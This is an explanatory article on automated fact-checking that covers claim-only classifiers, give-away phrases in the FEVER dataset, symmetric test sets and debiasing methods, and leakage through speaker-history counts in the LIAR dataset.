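# Automated fact-checking with evidence, knowledge graphs and speaker history, and the limits of judging a claim by its text alone

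## Why the text of a claim does not settle whether it is true

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether statements are true. The statement being checked, called the claim, may come from a speech, a news article, a social media post or the output of another program. The software returns a verdict, a label such as supported, refuted, half-true or not enough evidence. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States have checked claims by hand for years, and a single claim can take them hours or days. The usual reason for wanting to automate this work is the time it takes, given how many claims are in circulation.

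Vlachos and Riedel (2014) introduced the task to natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in a short workshop paper, *Fact Checking*. They defined it as assigning a truth value to a claim "made in a particular context". They examined 221 statements that PolitiFact and the British broadcaster Channel 4 had already checked, and judged 106 of them suitable for a dataset. They excluded claims about causes, claims about the future and claims whose verdict rested on data that was not available online. They used a five-point scale from true to false, because many political claims fall somewhere between. One of these was a statement by George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, that real household disposable income was rising. Income had risen in the most recent quarter on record and in the most recent full year, but it was lower over the latest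 four quarters than over the four before. The verdict was half-true, and a reader could not have reached it without income figures that Osborne's sentence did not contain.

### The stages of a check, and who uses the tools

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the task into three stages. Claim detection selects claims worth checking, such as "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January". It leaves out "water is wet", which isn't worth checking, and "I woke up at 7 am today", which can't be checked because nobody can collect the evidence. Evidence retrieval then finds relevant information outside the claim, and claim verification uses it to reach a verdict, sometimes with a written justification. For example, Donald Trump said in a 2020 debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs. Retrieval meant finding the employment figures,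 which showed a gain of about 450,000 before the pandemic, and verification meant comparing them with his number.

Finding evidence and judging it are separate steps, and either can fail on its own. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved the sentence that refutes the claim, and the language model acting as judge correctly concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as the verdict. An automatic rule found no passage to back that label and replaced it with "not enough information". In a test where the evidence was easy to find, one version of the system gave "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, even though the judge had the complete evidence for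 33 of them.

Professional fact-checkers mostly use automation for the early stages. The British charity Full Fact licenses software to more than 40 organisations in 30 countries. The software processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, picks out those with checkable claims and matches them against earlier fact-checks. Journalists then check the claims. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, found that 53.3% had built AI tools into their work. Only 5.8% expected AI to take the lead in that work over the next three years.

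Ordinary users have been less cautious. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) classified 169,137 public requests to Grok, the AI assistant on X, made between March and May 2025. In 17.8% of them, the user wanted to know whether a particular claim was true. By November 2026, one person could run a small checking operation at home. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes leaving an AI agent to check 82 circulating photographs overnight and finding the work nearly done in the morning. He rated the results far above what almost any human checker could produce, though many of them drew on older fact-checks of the same or similar pictures.

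Researchers have often been vague about which of these people they are building for. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, read 100 highly cited papers and found that 56% gave only a vague account of how anyone would use the result. Among papers that aimed to replace human fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and only 31% included any search for evidence.

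### Four kinds of input

What a fact-checking system can get right depends on its inputs. *Automated Fact Checking* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2018) surveys the field with this in mind, and four of the inputs it describes matter most for what follows.

A claim-only classifier uses the least information of any automated fact-checker, because it receives only the text of the claim. It learns from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to accompany each verdict, then applies those associations to new claims.

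An evidence-aware model also receives documents, such as encyclopedia articles, news reports, official statistics, search results or earlier fact-checks. Most such systems assume their sources are reliable. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the program has only compared the claim with a text, which may be wrong. An archive of earlier fact-checks helps only with claims that resemble something already in it.

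A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as links between entities, such as (London, capital of, United Kingdom). A program can look up the link that would confirm or contradict a claim, or use the surrounding links to estimate how plausible a missing link is. Look-up fails when the fact hasn't been entered, and no one can enter every fact in advance. Thorne and Vlachos point out that plausibility is also an unreliable guide, because an unlikely thing may still have happened, and improbable but believable claims are more likely to go viral. Both methods also require identifying which entity the claim is about. "Beckham played for Manchester United" is true if it refers to David Beckham but false if it refers to the American football player Odell Beckham Jr.

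Speaker history is a record of how fact-checkers rated a person's statements. Suppose they rated 70% of a politician's past statements false. Guessing "false" for the next one will be right more often than a coin toss, but the guess is based on the politician's record, so it would be the same whatever the next statement said. Thorne and Vlachos treat such information as a prior, an estimate formed before anyone examines the facts.

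### A verdict depends on the claim and on the world

A slide from a talk, Vlachos (2022), in *Fact Checking as a Conversation*, shows the claim that the United Kingdom has ten times Italy's number of immigrants. Beside it stands a small table: in 2016 the figures were 5.64 million for the UK and 5.03 million for Italy. The claim is false. Had Italy's figure been 564,000, the same sentence would have been true. In symbols,

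y = f(c, w)

where c is the claim, w is the state of the world and y is the verdict. Altering w while leaving c alone can alter y.

A claim-only classifier receives c and has no access to w. It must therefore give the same answer in both versions of the immigration example, and in one of them the answer is wrong. This puts a ceiling on its accuracy. Let P(true | c) be the probability that a claim is true given its text and nothing more, and P(false | c) the probability that it is false. The classifier does best by choosing whichever label is more probable, and it is then right with a probability equal to the larger of the two. Over a whole collection of claims,

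best possible accuracy = average over claims of max( P(true | c), P(false | c) ).

A bigger classifier or more training examples may bring a system closer to this number but cannot take the system past it, because the input lacks the information needed to do better.

In the actual world, at a given moment, a fully specified claim is either true or false, so one of the two probabilities is 1 and the ceiling is 100%. But a classifier could reach that ceiling only if it already stored the answer to every claim, and those answers would amount to w. Without stored facts, it can only group a new claim with others that look similar and judge it by how often claims in that group were false.

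Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims contain a negation such as "not" or "never", and 90% of those are false, while 60% of the other 700 are true. A program that always answers "false" is right about 270 + 280 = 550 claims, or 55%. A program that answers "false" when it finds a negation and "true" otherwise is right about 270 + 420 = 690 claims, or 69%. It gains 14 percentage points without checking any facts, but no program that only detects whether a negation is present can score higher on these claims.

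The gain comes from how this particular set of claims was made, perhaps because people wrote the false ones by inserting "not" into true sentences. Suppose another set of 1,000 claims also has 300 with negations, but 55% of claims are false whether or not they contain one. The same program now gets 165 of the claims with negations and 315 of the others right. Its total of 480, or 48%, is worse than the 55% it would get by always answering "false", and no other rule based on negation can beat 55%.

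Vlachos and Riedel thought a classifier trained only on labelled statements was unlikely to succeed, because the statements that journalists check do not contain the necessary knowledge of the world, or of the time and place. Guo and colleagues also worry about well-presented falsehoods, including machine-written ones. Anyone who writes a false claim can leave out the phrases that a classifier has learned to associate with falsehood.

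Wording can still be useful. A rule that is right 69% of the time could help human checkers decide which claims to check first, provided those claims resemble the collection that produced the rule. The text is also often the right basis for claim detection. Full Fact's software, for example, filters out predictions, which can largely be identified from their wording.

A claim can change from true to false while its wording stays the same. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) gives the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player Simona Halep until she won in July 2019. A program that consults her Wikipedia page should reverse its verdict once an editor has updated the page. A claim-only classifier that has learned to link "failed to" with falsehood would answer "false" both before and after her win because of that phrase, so its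 answer would be wrong until she won and correct afterwards.

Adding a date to a claim, as in "Halep had not won Wimbledon by June 2019", makes clear which state of the world is in question, but a reader still has to find out what that state was. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) notes that the truth of many claims depends on when the claim and its evidence hold. For example, a copy of Halep's page from early 2019 would mislead a program that relied on it in August.

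### Two meanings of "claim-only"

The argument so far concerns classifiers that learn wording, and large language models complicate it. A language model may also receive only the claim, but it can use parametric knowledge, meaning facts it absorbed in training and stores in its parameters. "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome" have the same construction, so a classifier that has learned only phrasing has little basis for telling them apart, but a language model can do so. In the notation above, it computes something like g(c, w₀), where w₀ is an incomplete record of the world up to the end of its training data.

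In *Language Models as Fact Checkers?*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to check claims using the facts stored in the parameters of BERT, a language model from Google. Their program hid the last named entity in a claim and had BERT fill the gap. A second model then compared the completed sentence with the original claim and predicted the verdict. In trials of the gap-filling step, BERT correctly completed "Kuching is the capital of" with "Sarawak". But it completed "Tim Roth was born in" with "London", where the claim had the year 1961. Wikipedia usually gives birth years in brackets after the name and uses "was born in" for places, so the wording of the prompt determined the answer, and a model can fail to produce a fact even when its parameters store it.

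Later methods read a model's internal activity. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as producing a truth score from only the claim's text and the model's stored knowledge. The accuracy ceiling for wording does not apply to such a system in the same way, because the model has learned some facts about the world in training. Its accuracy is instead limited by the gap between w₀ and w. A model whose training data ended in June 2019 would hold an outdated answer about Halep a month later.

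It can be hard to tell from an experiment whether a claim-only system relies on stored facts or on give-away phrases. A language model fine-tuned on labelled claims may use either or both, and a good score does not show which. This question arises with FEVER, a benchmark of claims derived from Wikipedia, where claim-only classifiers came surprisingly close to systems that received the evidence.

### Reading the scores

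Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can make a system look good even if it ignores the claims. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, 2021) uses claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, 64.3% of which are labelled "false". A program that always answers "false" scores 64.3% on them.

Macro F1 corrects for this. It is based on each label's precision (the share of claims given the label that should have it) and recall (the share of claims that should have the label that were given it). The F1 score for a label is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. On the Snopes claims, the program that always answers "false" has an F1 of about 0.78 for that label and 0 for the other four, so its macro F1 is 0.16. Lee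 and colleagues' system had F1 scores of 0.51 for refuted claims, 0.57 for supported ones and 0.24 for those with not enough information. Its macro F1 was therefore 0.44, somewhat below its accuracy of 49%, because it found only 15% of the claims in the last category.

ROC-AUC suits systems that return a score instead of a label. It is the percentage chance that the system gives a random false claim a higher suspicion score than a random true one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two false claims get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true claims get 0.6 and 0.2. The false claim scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 75, compared with 50 for guessing.

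The two invented collections of 1,000 claims come out as follows.

| Collection | Rule | Accuracy | Macro F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation goes with falsehood | Always "false" | 55% | 0.35 | 50 |
| Negation goes with falsehood | "False" if negated | 69% | 0.68 | 71 |
| Negation unrelated to truth | Always "false" | 55% | 0.35 | 50 |
| Negation unrelated to truth | "False" if negated | 48% | 0.47 | 50 |

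On the first collection, the negation rule scores higher than the constant answer on all three measures, with the largest lead on macro F1. On the second, it still scores higher on macro F1 because it uses both labels. A program can get a respectable score on any of these measures without checking anything, so the way to test whether it checks claims is to change the test claims or the inputs and see how the score changes.

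## What a model learns from wording alone: the FEVER experiments

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a dataset of 185,445 claims with verdicts and evidence from Wikipedia. Earlier datasets for this kind of checking held only a few hundred claims. Researchers later trained many fact-checking systems on FEVER, so a flaw in its claims could affect all of those systems.

For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), 50 trained annotators produced the claims and labels in two stages. In the first, an annotator received a sentence from the opening section of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote short claims that followed from it. The annotator then altered the claims by rephrasing or negating them, swapping in something similar or dissimilar, or making them more general or more specific. Some of these changes left a true claim true, while others made it false or impossible to check.

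In the second stage, annotators who knew which page a claim came from, but not which sentence, gave it one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences that justified their choice. They had to go by the text alone, so "Shakira is Canadian" counted as not enough information. A sentence describing her as a Colombian singer doesn't rule out dual citizenship.

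The weak point was the wording of the false claims. In trials, most annotators had trouble negating a sentence without adding "not". Thorne and colleagues gave them more examples and had the interface highlight alterations that contained the word, to discourage its use. People negating a claim without "not" are likely to use "failed to", "refused to" or "has yet to", and these phrases were among the strongest clues to the verdict.

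### A classifier that sees only the claim

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* tested how well a classifier could label FEVER claims using only clues in their wording. A version of BERT learned to predict FEVER's three labels from the claims alone. It correctly labeled 61.7% of the claims in the development set, a part of FEVER kept out of training. Each label accounts for a third of that set, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%. NSMN, the leading system in a competition based on FEVER, used evidence and scored 69.7%, only eight points more than BERT.

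BERT might have stored some of the answers, because Google had trained it on Wikipedia, the source of the FEVER claims. It correctly judged "Trevor Griffiths was born on April 4, 1935", which contains no obvious clue. To find out how much stored facts contributed, the experimenters trained two versions of InferSent, an older type of classifier that represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. One version used GloVe embeddings, which carry some knowledge of the world because they come from a large body of ordinary text, and the other used random numbers.

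| System | Input | Accuracy on three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same label | None | 33.3% |
| InferSent, random embeddings | Claim | 54.1% |
| InferSent, GloVe embeddings | Claim | 57.3% |
| BERT | Claim | 61.7% |
| NSMN | Claim and evidence | 69.7% |

The GloVe embeddings added only 3.2 points. Without them, the classifier had no prior information about any word, yet it still scored more than 20 points higher than always giving the same answer. It could hardly have memorised facts about the subjects of the test claims, because Thorne and colleagues ensured that no Wikipedia page supplied claims to both the training and test sets. The control without embeddings does not explain BERT's 4.4-point lead over the GloVe version, which could have come from stored facts or from a better model of phrasing.

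The eight-point gap between BERT and NSMN is also a poor measure of the value of evidence, because a system that has to find its own evidence often fails to. Thorne and colleagues' first system scored 52.1% with the evidence it found, less than BERT scored with none. When they supplied the right sentences, its accuracy rose to 80.8%.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) made a cleaner comparison by giving both kinds of input to RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Adding evidence to the claims raised RoBERTa's score from 61.5% to 88.9%. Without the claims labelled "not enough information", evidence raised the score from 79.1% to 92.2%. Guessing between the two remaining labels gives about 50%, so the model achieved more than two thirds of its improvement over guessing from the claims alone.

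### Which phrases give the verdict away

To find the clues, *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* ranked the two-word phrases in the training claims by local mutual information (LMI), a measure of how strongly a phrase and a label go together. For a phrase w and a label l,

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) ).

Here p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that are in claims with label l, and p(l) is the label's overall share. The logarithm of their ratio is zero if the phrase has no connection with the label and grows as the connection gets stronger. The factor p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are this phrase in a claim with this label, so it favours common phrases. Without it, a phrase that occurred only once, in a refuted claim, would rank at the top of the list.

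| Phrase | LMI for "refuted", in millionths | Share refuted in training | Share refuted in development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| does not | 680 | 78% | 68% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% | 96% |
| to be | 438 | 50% | 65% |
| unable to | 369 | 88% | 95% |

Only about a fifth of the training claims are refuted, so "did not" makes that label about four times as likely. "To be" is a much weaker sign than "unable to" but ranks higher because it is more common. Most of the shares are higher in the development set, partly because a third of the claims there are refuted. The phrases are still associated with the same label in both sets, so a classifier that learns the association in training benefits from it when tested.

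Some phrases also predicted that a claim was supported. In the training set, 90% of the claims that contained "at least one" were supported, according to slides from a talk on *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. An example is "There has been at least one windstorm in Stanley Park". The phrase probably comes from the instruction to make claims more general, and a more general version of a true claim usually remains true.

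### A test on which wording is useless

The symmetric test set checks whether systems with access to evidence also relied on wording, which these associations do not show. It combines a claim and its evidence from FEVER with a second claim and a second piece of evidence, both written to reverse the facts.

One original claim was "Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life." The original evidence refuted it by placing him in a Los Angeles street gang. The new claim, that he had moved from Cuba to California at 15, agrees with that evidence. In the new evidence, a sentence invented for the test, he was born in Havana and stayed in Cuba until he died. This supports the original claim and refutes the new one. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs.

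| Claim | Real evidence: member of a Los Angeles gang | Invented evidence: never left Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| He stayed in Cuba his whole life | Refuted | Supported |
| He moved to California at 15 | Supported | Refuted |

Each claim appears once with each label, so a program that reads only the claim is right exactly half the time, whether it relies on phrases or on stored facts. A program that reads only the evidence is also right half the time.

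The full set contains 956 pairs made from 239 original pairs that NSMN had judged correctly. Two people labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases. The table gives the accuracy of three models that use evidence, both on supported and refuted claims from FEVER and on the new pairs. NSMN is a variation on ESIM, an older type of neural network.

| Model | FEVER | New pairs |
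|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

Part of this fall comes from the scoring. The figures cover only the newly made pairs, not the 239 originals, so each original claim appears only once, with the opposite of its FEVER label. A classifier that follows FEVER's patterns will tend to get these claims wrong and can score below 50%. The training data also had three labels, while the new pairs have only two, so "not enough information" is always a wrong answer. The extra label may have lowered the scores a good deal. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained BERT without it and reported 72.1% on a symmetric set of the same design, before applying any remedy.

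Facts that BERT learned in training may explain some of the remaining errors. The invented evidence contradicts the real world; for example, it has the basketball player Magic Johnson playing only for the Giants. BERT's training on Wikipedia could have led it to favour the Lakers, his actual team, regardless of the evidence. That would be a failure to use the evidence, but not one caused by give-away phrases.

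These points make the size of the drop uncertain, but they don't account for all of it. The new pairs use only words that also occur in FEVER. If NSMN had reached 81.8% by comparing claims with evidence, it should not have lost 23 points on them.

### Weakening the clues in training

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* also proposed a remedy, which is to give more weight to training claims that go against the pattern, such as supported claims that contain "did not". Each training example i receives an extra weight αᵢ of zero or more. The bias of phrase j towards label c is then

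b(j, c) = (sum of 1 + αᵢ over claims with phrase j and label c) / (sum of 1 + αᵢ over all claims with phrase j).

Before training begins, a program looks for the weights that minimise

Σⱼ max over c of b(j, c) + λ‖α‖.

The first term adds up the largest label share for each phrase. With three labels, the lowest possible value of that share is one third, which occurs when all three labels have equal shares. The second term penalises large weights. In training, the model's error on each example is multiplied by 1 + αᵢ.

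If ten claims contain "did not", and eight are labelled refuted, one supported and one "not enough information", then giving each of the last two an extra weight of 7 makes each count as much as eight claims, which balances the three labels. On FEVER, re-weighting reduced the refuted share of claims containing "did not" from 83% to 35%.

Re-weighting raised accuracy on the new pairs by 3.4 points for ESIM and 3.3 for BERT, but lowered it on the original FEVER claims by 4.8 points for ESIM and 1.6 for BERT. Some loss is expected because the original claims contain the same give-aways, and a model that relies on them less will get some easy claims wrong. But the loss for BERT disappeared when Schuster, Shah and colleagues later ran the experiment five times with different random starting points. On average, re-weighting raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs from 57.5% to 61.6%, while its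 accuracy on FEVER was 85.85% without re-weighting and 85.95% with it.

That is a gain of about 4 points, compared with a 28-point gap between the two tests. Either common phrases were only a small part of the problem, or balancing how often they appeared with each label did not stop the model from using them.

### Later remedies

A list of phrases can miss longer or subtler patterns. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) therefore used a claim-only model to identify claims that are easy to label without evidence. One version of the method, product of experts, multiplies the probabilities from the claim-only model and the main model during training. If the claim-only model is confident in the right label, the product is already close to correct, and the main model learns little from that example. It learns more from claims whose wording is uninformative or misleading.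 This raised accuracy on the symmetric pairs by 9.8 points.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaced the claim-only model with a small, weak language model, so that nobody had to specify in advance where the clues were. The weak model scored 69.4% on FEVER and 43.1% on the symmetric pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training against it raised BERT's symmetric accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0% but lowered its FEVER accuracy by 3.6 points. The product of experts with a claim-only model had the better trade-off, with a symmetric accuracy of 66.3% and a loss of 1.5 points on FEVER.

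Another approach is to collect training data in which the claim's wording alone does not determine the verdict. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) drew on Wikipedia's editing history. Annotators examined 304,671 revised sentences and found that 107,056 of the revisions had changed a fact. Other annotators then wrote claims whose verdict depended on which version of the sentence was used as evidence. For example, one edit raised the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. The old sentence refuted the claim that there had been more than 400 cases, and the new one supported it.

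The resulting dataset, VitaminC, also contains invented revisions of FEVER evidence, which follow the symmetric design. On the part based on real revisions, a claim-only classifier scored 50%, the same as a program that always answers "supported". Evidence-aware models trained only on FEVER also did poorly on the real revisions. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, scored 95.1% on FEVER but 54.8% on the real revisions. Training it on both datasets raised its score on the real revisions to 86.3% and lowered its FEVER score by less than a point.

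A more direct measure is how often a model changes its verdict when the evidence changes. The FEVER-trained model did so in 56% of the cases where it should have, and the model trained on both datasets did so in 86%. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER whose evidence includes table cells as well as sentences, reports steps taken while building the dataset to minimise clues in the wording of claims.

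The 2023 method of Xu and colleagues leaves the training data alone and corrects the answer afterwards. They train one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone, then subtract the second model's output from the first:

corrected output = output(claim, evidence) − output(claim).

In one of their examples, the claim and the evidence each list four American states that allow execution by electric chair. The lists differ in one state, Idaho in one and Virginia in the other, so the evidence refutes the claim. The claim-only model gave "supported" a probability of 0.98, and the model with evidence lowered it only to 0.89. Subtracting the claim-only probabilities from those of the model with evidence gives −0.09 for "supported" and +0.09 for "refuted", so the corrected verdict is "refuted".

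This method raised BERT's accuracy from 72.1% to 84.7% on the symmetric pairs, compared with 73.4% for re-weighting and 76.4% for the product of experts. It also raised accuracy from 78.1% to 90.2% on a set of FEVER claims that a claim-only model gets wrong. The second gain is less impressive than it looks, because a correction that pushes away from the claim-only answer is bound to help when that answer is always wrong. The symmetric pairs favour the method for a similar reason, because the 717 pairs include each original claim only with its label reversed. Xu and colleagues report that subtraction can remove useful information when a claim contains no obvious clue.

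### Beyond FEVER

Annotators wrote FEVER's claims for the dataset, so real-life claims might not have similar give-aways in their wording. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reported that they do, but argued that the problem is worse in FEVER because its claims were produced artificially. On MultiFC, a collection of claims from fact-checking websites, RoBERTa did better with the claim alone than with the claim and an accompanying text. The paper attributed this to the accompanying text not really being evidence.

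Xu and colleagues took the opposite view of which kind of clue is worse, because real-world claims also mention people. In a collection of such claims, a name such as Donald Trump's may appear more often in false ones, and a classifier can learn to react to the name. "Failed to" predicted falsehood because of instructions given to annotators, so there is little reason to expect it to work elsewhere, whereas a name may keep working for as long as fact-checkers choose the same sort of claims about that person.

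Another line of research looks for signs of falsehood in style, on the theory that people write differently when they deceive. *Truth of Varying Shades*, a 2017 paper by Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, compared trusted news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The unreliable articles used swear words seven times as often, "you" nearly seven times as often, and numbers less than half as often. A classifier that sorted articles into the four types by their words and short phrases reached an F1 score of 0.91 on new articles from outlets in its training data. On articles from other outlets it scored 0.65, compared with 0.26 for random guessing. Much of what it had learned was therefore the style of particular publications.

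Style was much less useful for single statements. Rashkin and colleagues also tested classifiers on quotations that PolitiFact had rated, keeping each speaker's statements in one part of the data so that a model could not improve its score by recognising the speaker. With the ratings merged into two labels, the best macro F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.39 for always choosing the more common label and about 0.49 for a coin toss. With all six ratings, the best score was 0.22, compared with about 0.16 for a random choice.

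*Truth over Tricks* (2025) looked for four shortcuts of this kind in misinformation datasets: sentiment, topic, subjective or neutral style, and perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. Detectors often use these features because they raise benchmark scores, which is also why the paper treats them as likely shortcuts.

*UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for surface patterns that should be irrelevant to a text classifier's task. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns, writing each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. This code can capture features of sentence structure that a ranking of two-word phrases would miss.

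Machine-written text is a harder case for style-based detection, because honest and dishonest users may use the same program. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested this with Grover, a language model for news with its own detector. In one experiment, Grover added an answer to a question at the end of a CNN article, and people labelled the answer true or false. After training on such examples, the detector told true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of this accuracy came from answer length, since longer answers had more chances to contain an error. On false answers of up to ten words, accuracy fell to 62%.

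In the other experiment, a program altered *New York Times* articles by deleting some negations and inserting the same number elsewhere, so counting negations could not reveal the changes. The detector was right 53% of the time with two changes per article and 65% of the time with ten.

The same detector was 95% accurate at distinguishing articles written entirely by humans from those that ended with a single machine-written sentence. This is useful against impersonation, but it doesn't show whether the sentence is true.

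Two volunteers also judged about 100 of the articles with added answers. One had only the text and reached an F1 score of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other could consult outside sources and reached 0.84. Because there was only one person in each condition, the size of the difference is uncertain.

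## Adding the speaker's record: the LIAR dataset and its successors

The wording of a politician's claim is a weak guide to whether it is true, so researchers have tried giving classifiers information about who made it. Much of this work uses LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short claims rated by PolitiFact, which Wang (2017) introduced in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*. The claims date mainly from 2007 to 2016 and come from sources such as speeches, interviews, campaign advertisements and tweets.

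LIAR has six labels: pants on fire (for false and ridiculous claims), false, barely true, half true, mostly true and true. For example, Donald Trump said in the speech announcing his run for president that gross domestic product had just been below zero and that this never happens. PolitiFact found that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years and rated the claim pants on fire.

Each claim comes with its subject, its context and the speaker's name, job, home state and party. It also has a speaker history, which counts the speaker's ratings in five categories. Mitt Romney's history shows 19 ratings of pants on fire, 32 of false, 34 of barely true, 58 of half true and 33 of mostly true. The history has no count for "true", so it leaves out a politician's most accurate statements.

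### What the extra fields added

Wang's model has one part for the text, a convolutional neural network (CNN), and another for the remaining fields. The CNN turns each word into a list of numbers and slides small filters along the sentence. Each filter responds to a pattern in a few neighbouring words, and the network keeps each filter's strongest response.

The other part also represents the fields, including the history counts, as lists of numbers, which start out random and are adjusted during training. These lists pass through separate filters and then through an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information from earlier items. The model joins the outputs of the two parts, and a final layer gives a probability for each of the six labels.

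The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on two sets of claims kept out of training. Wang used the validation set of 1,284 claims to adjust the models' settings and the other set of 1,283 for the final test.

| Input | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the same label) | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Text | 26.0% | 27.0% |
| Text and subject | 26.3% | 23.5% |
| Text and speaker's name | 27.7% | 24.8% |
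| Text and job | 27.0% | 25.8% |
| Text and home state | 24.6% | 25.6% |
| Text and party | 25.9% | 24.8% |
| Text and context | 25.1% | 24.3% |
| Text and speaker history | 24.6% | 24.1% |
| Text and all fields | 24.7% | 27.4% |

Every field lowered test accuracy when Wang added it on its own, and speaker history lowered it by 2.9 points. Adding all the fields at once raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or about five claims. On the validation set, the same combination did worse than the text alone. With this many claims, chance can easily move a score near 27% by two points in either direction. These figures don't support Wang's conclusion that combining the fields with the text brings significant improvements.

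### When the history contains the answer

The history counts include the rating of the claim being judged, a flaw that Wang's paper points out. Suppose PolitiFact has rated only one claim by a county commissioner, and the verdict was false. Her history then has a 1 in the "false" column and zeros in the others. If the verdict had been half true, the 1 would be in the "half true" column, and if it had been true, all five counts would be zero. A model can therefore get her verdict right from the counts alone.

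If she had two ratings, one false and one half true, the history would narrow the answer to those two labels. Romney's history has 176 ratings, so any one of them reveals very little. But LIAR has 3,341 speakers, who average fewer than four claims each. A few politicians account for hundreds, so many other speakers must have only one or two.

Wang advises subtracting the current verdict from the counts before using them. This solves the problem for the commissioner, whose history becomes all zeros whatever the verdict, but it can reveal the verdict for other speakers. If a speaker has three false ratings and two half-true ones, subtraction leaves each false claim with a history of two false and two half true, and each half-true claim with three false and one half true. A model trained on some of this speaker's claims could learn which history goes with which verdict and apply that to the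 rest.

A safer method is to count only the ratings that PolitiFact had published before the speaker made the claim. LIAR's totals also include later ratings. In *Dataset Truthfulness Counts*, a post on the dataset's page at Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, thecoder5311 asks what the counts mean and cites a claim about Hillary Clinton that is listed with 160 half-true ratings. Barack Obama made that claim during the 2008 primaries, when PolitiFact was less than a year old, so most of those ratings must have come later. A model that uses them judges his claim as a candidate partly by what he later said as president.

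Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, describe the counts as covering only the claims in the training set, which would keep the test verdicts out of them. However, Wang, who built the dataset, states that each history includes the current claim.

### Larger gains from speaker profiles

Later experiments reported much larger gains from the same information. Long, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles*, used one LSTM for the text and another for the speaker's profile. In some versions, the profile also influenced how much attention the model paid to each word. The weight of word i was

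αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ),

where eᵢ is a score that the model computes from the word in its context, the speaker's profile and the topic. The weights add up to 1, and the model represents the claim as the weighted sum of its words. The same word can thus count for more when one politician uses it than when another does.

| Input | Test accuracy without attention | Test accuracy with attention |
|---|---|---|
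| Text | 24.5% | 25.5% |
| Text and party | 24.6% | 25.7% |
| Text and job | 24.7% | 25.7% |
| Text and location of speech | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Text, party, job and location | 27.5% | 27.9% |
| Text and speaker history | 36.8% | 38.5% |
| Text and all four fields | 39.9% | 41.5% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from speaker history, which adds 12 or 13 points on its own. Party, job and location together add only two or three. Long and colleagues describe the history as a count of inaccurate statements in past speeches and do not mention subtracting the current verdict. If they left it in, including it could explain the whole gain. A model that gets 24.5% of claims right would gain about 12 points if the history revealed the answer for one claim in six.

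Alternatively, their model may have made better use of genuine information about speakers than Wang's did. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but a test using only earlier ratings could.

Kirilin and Strube (2018), in *Exploiting a speaker’s credibility to detect fake news*, replaced LIAR's speaker history with a larger one called Speaker2Credit. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (Oshikawa, Qian and Wang, 2018) reports that their model's accuracy was 41.5% with LIAR's own fields and 45.7% with the new history, and that the model gave more attention to the speaker's credibility than to the claim.

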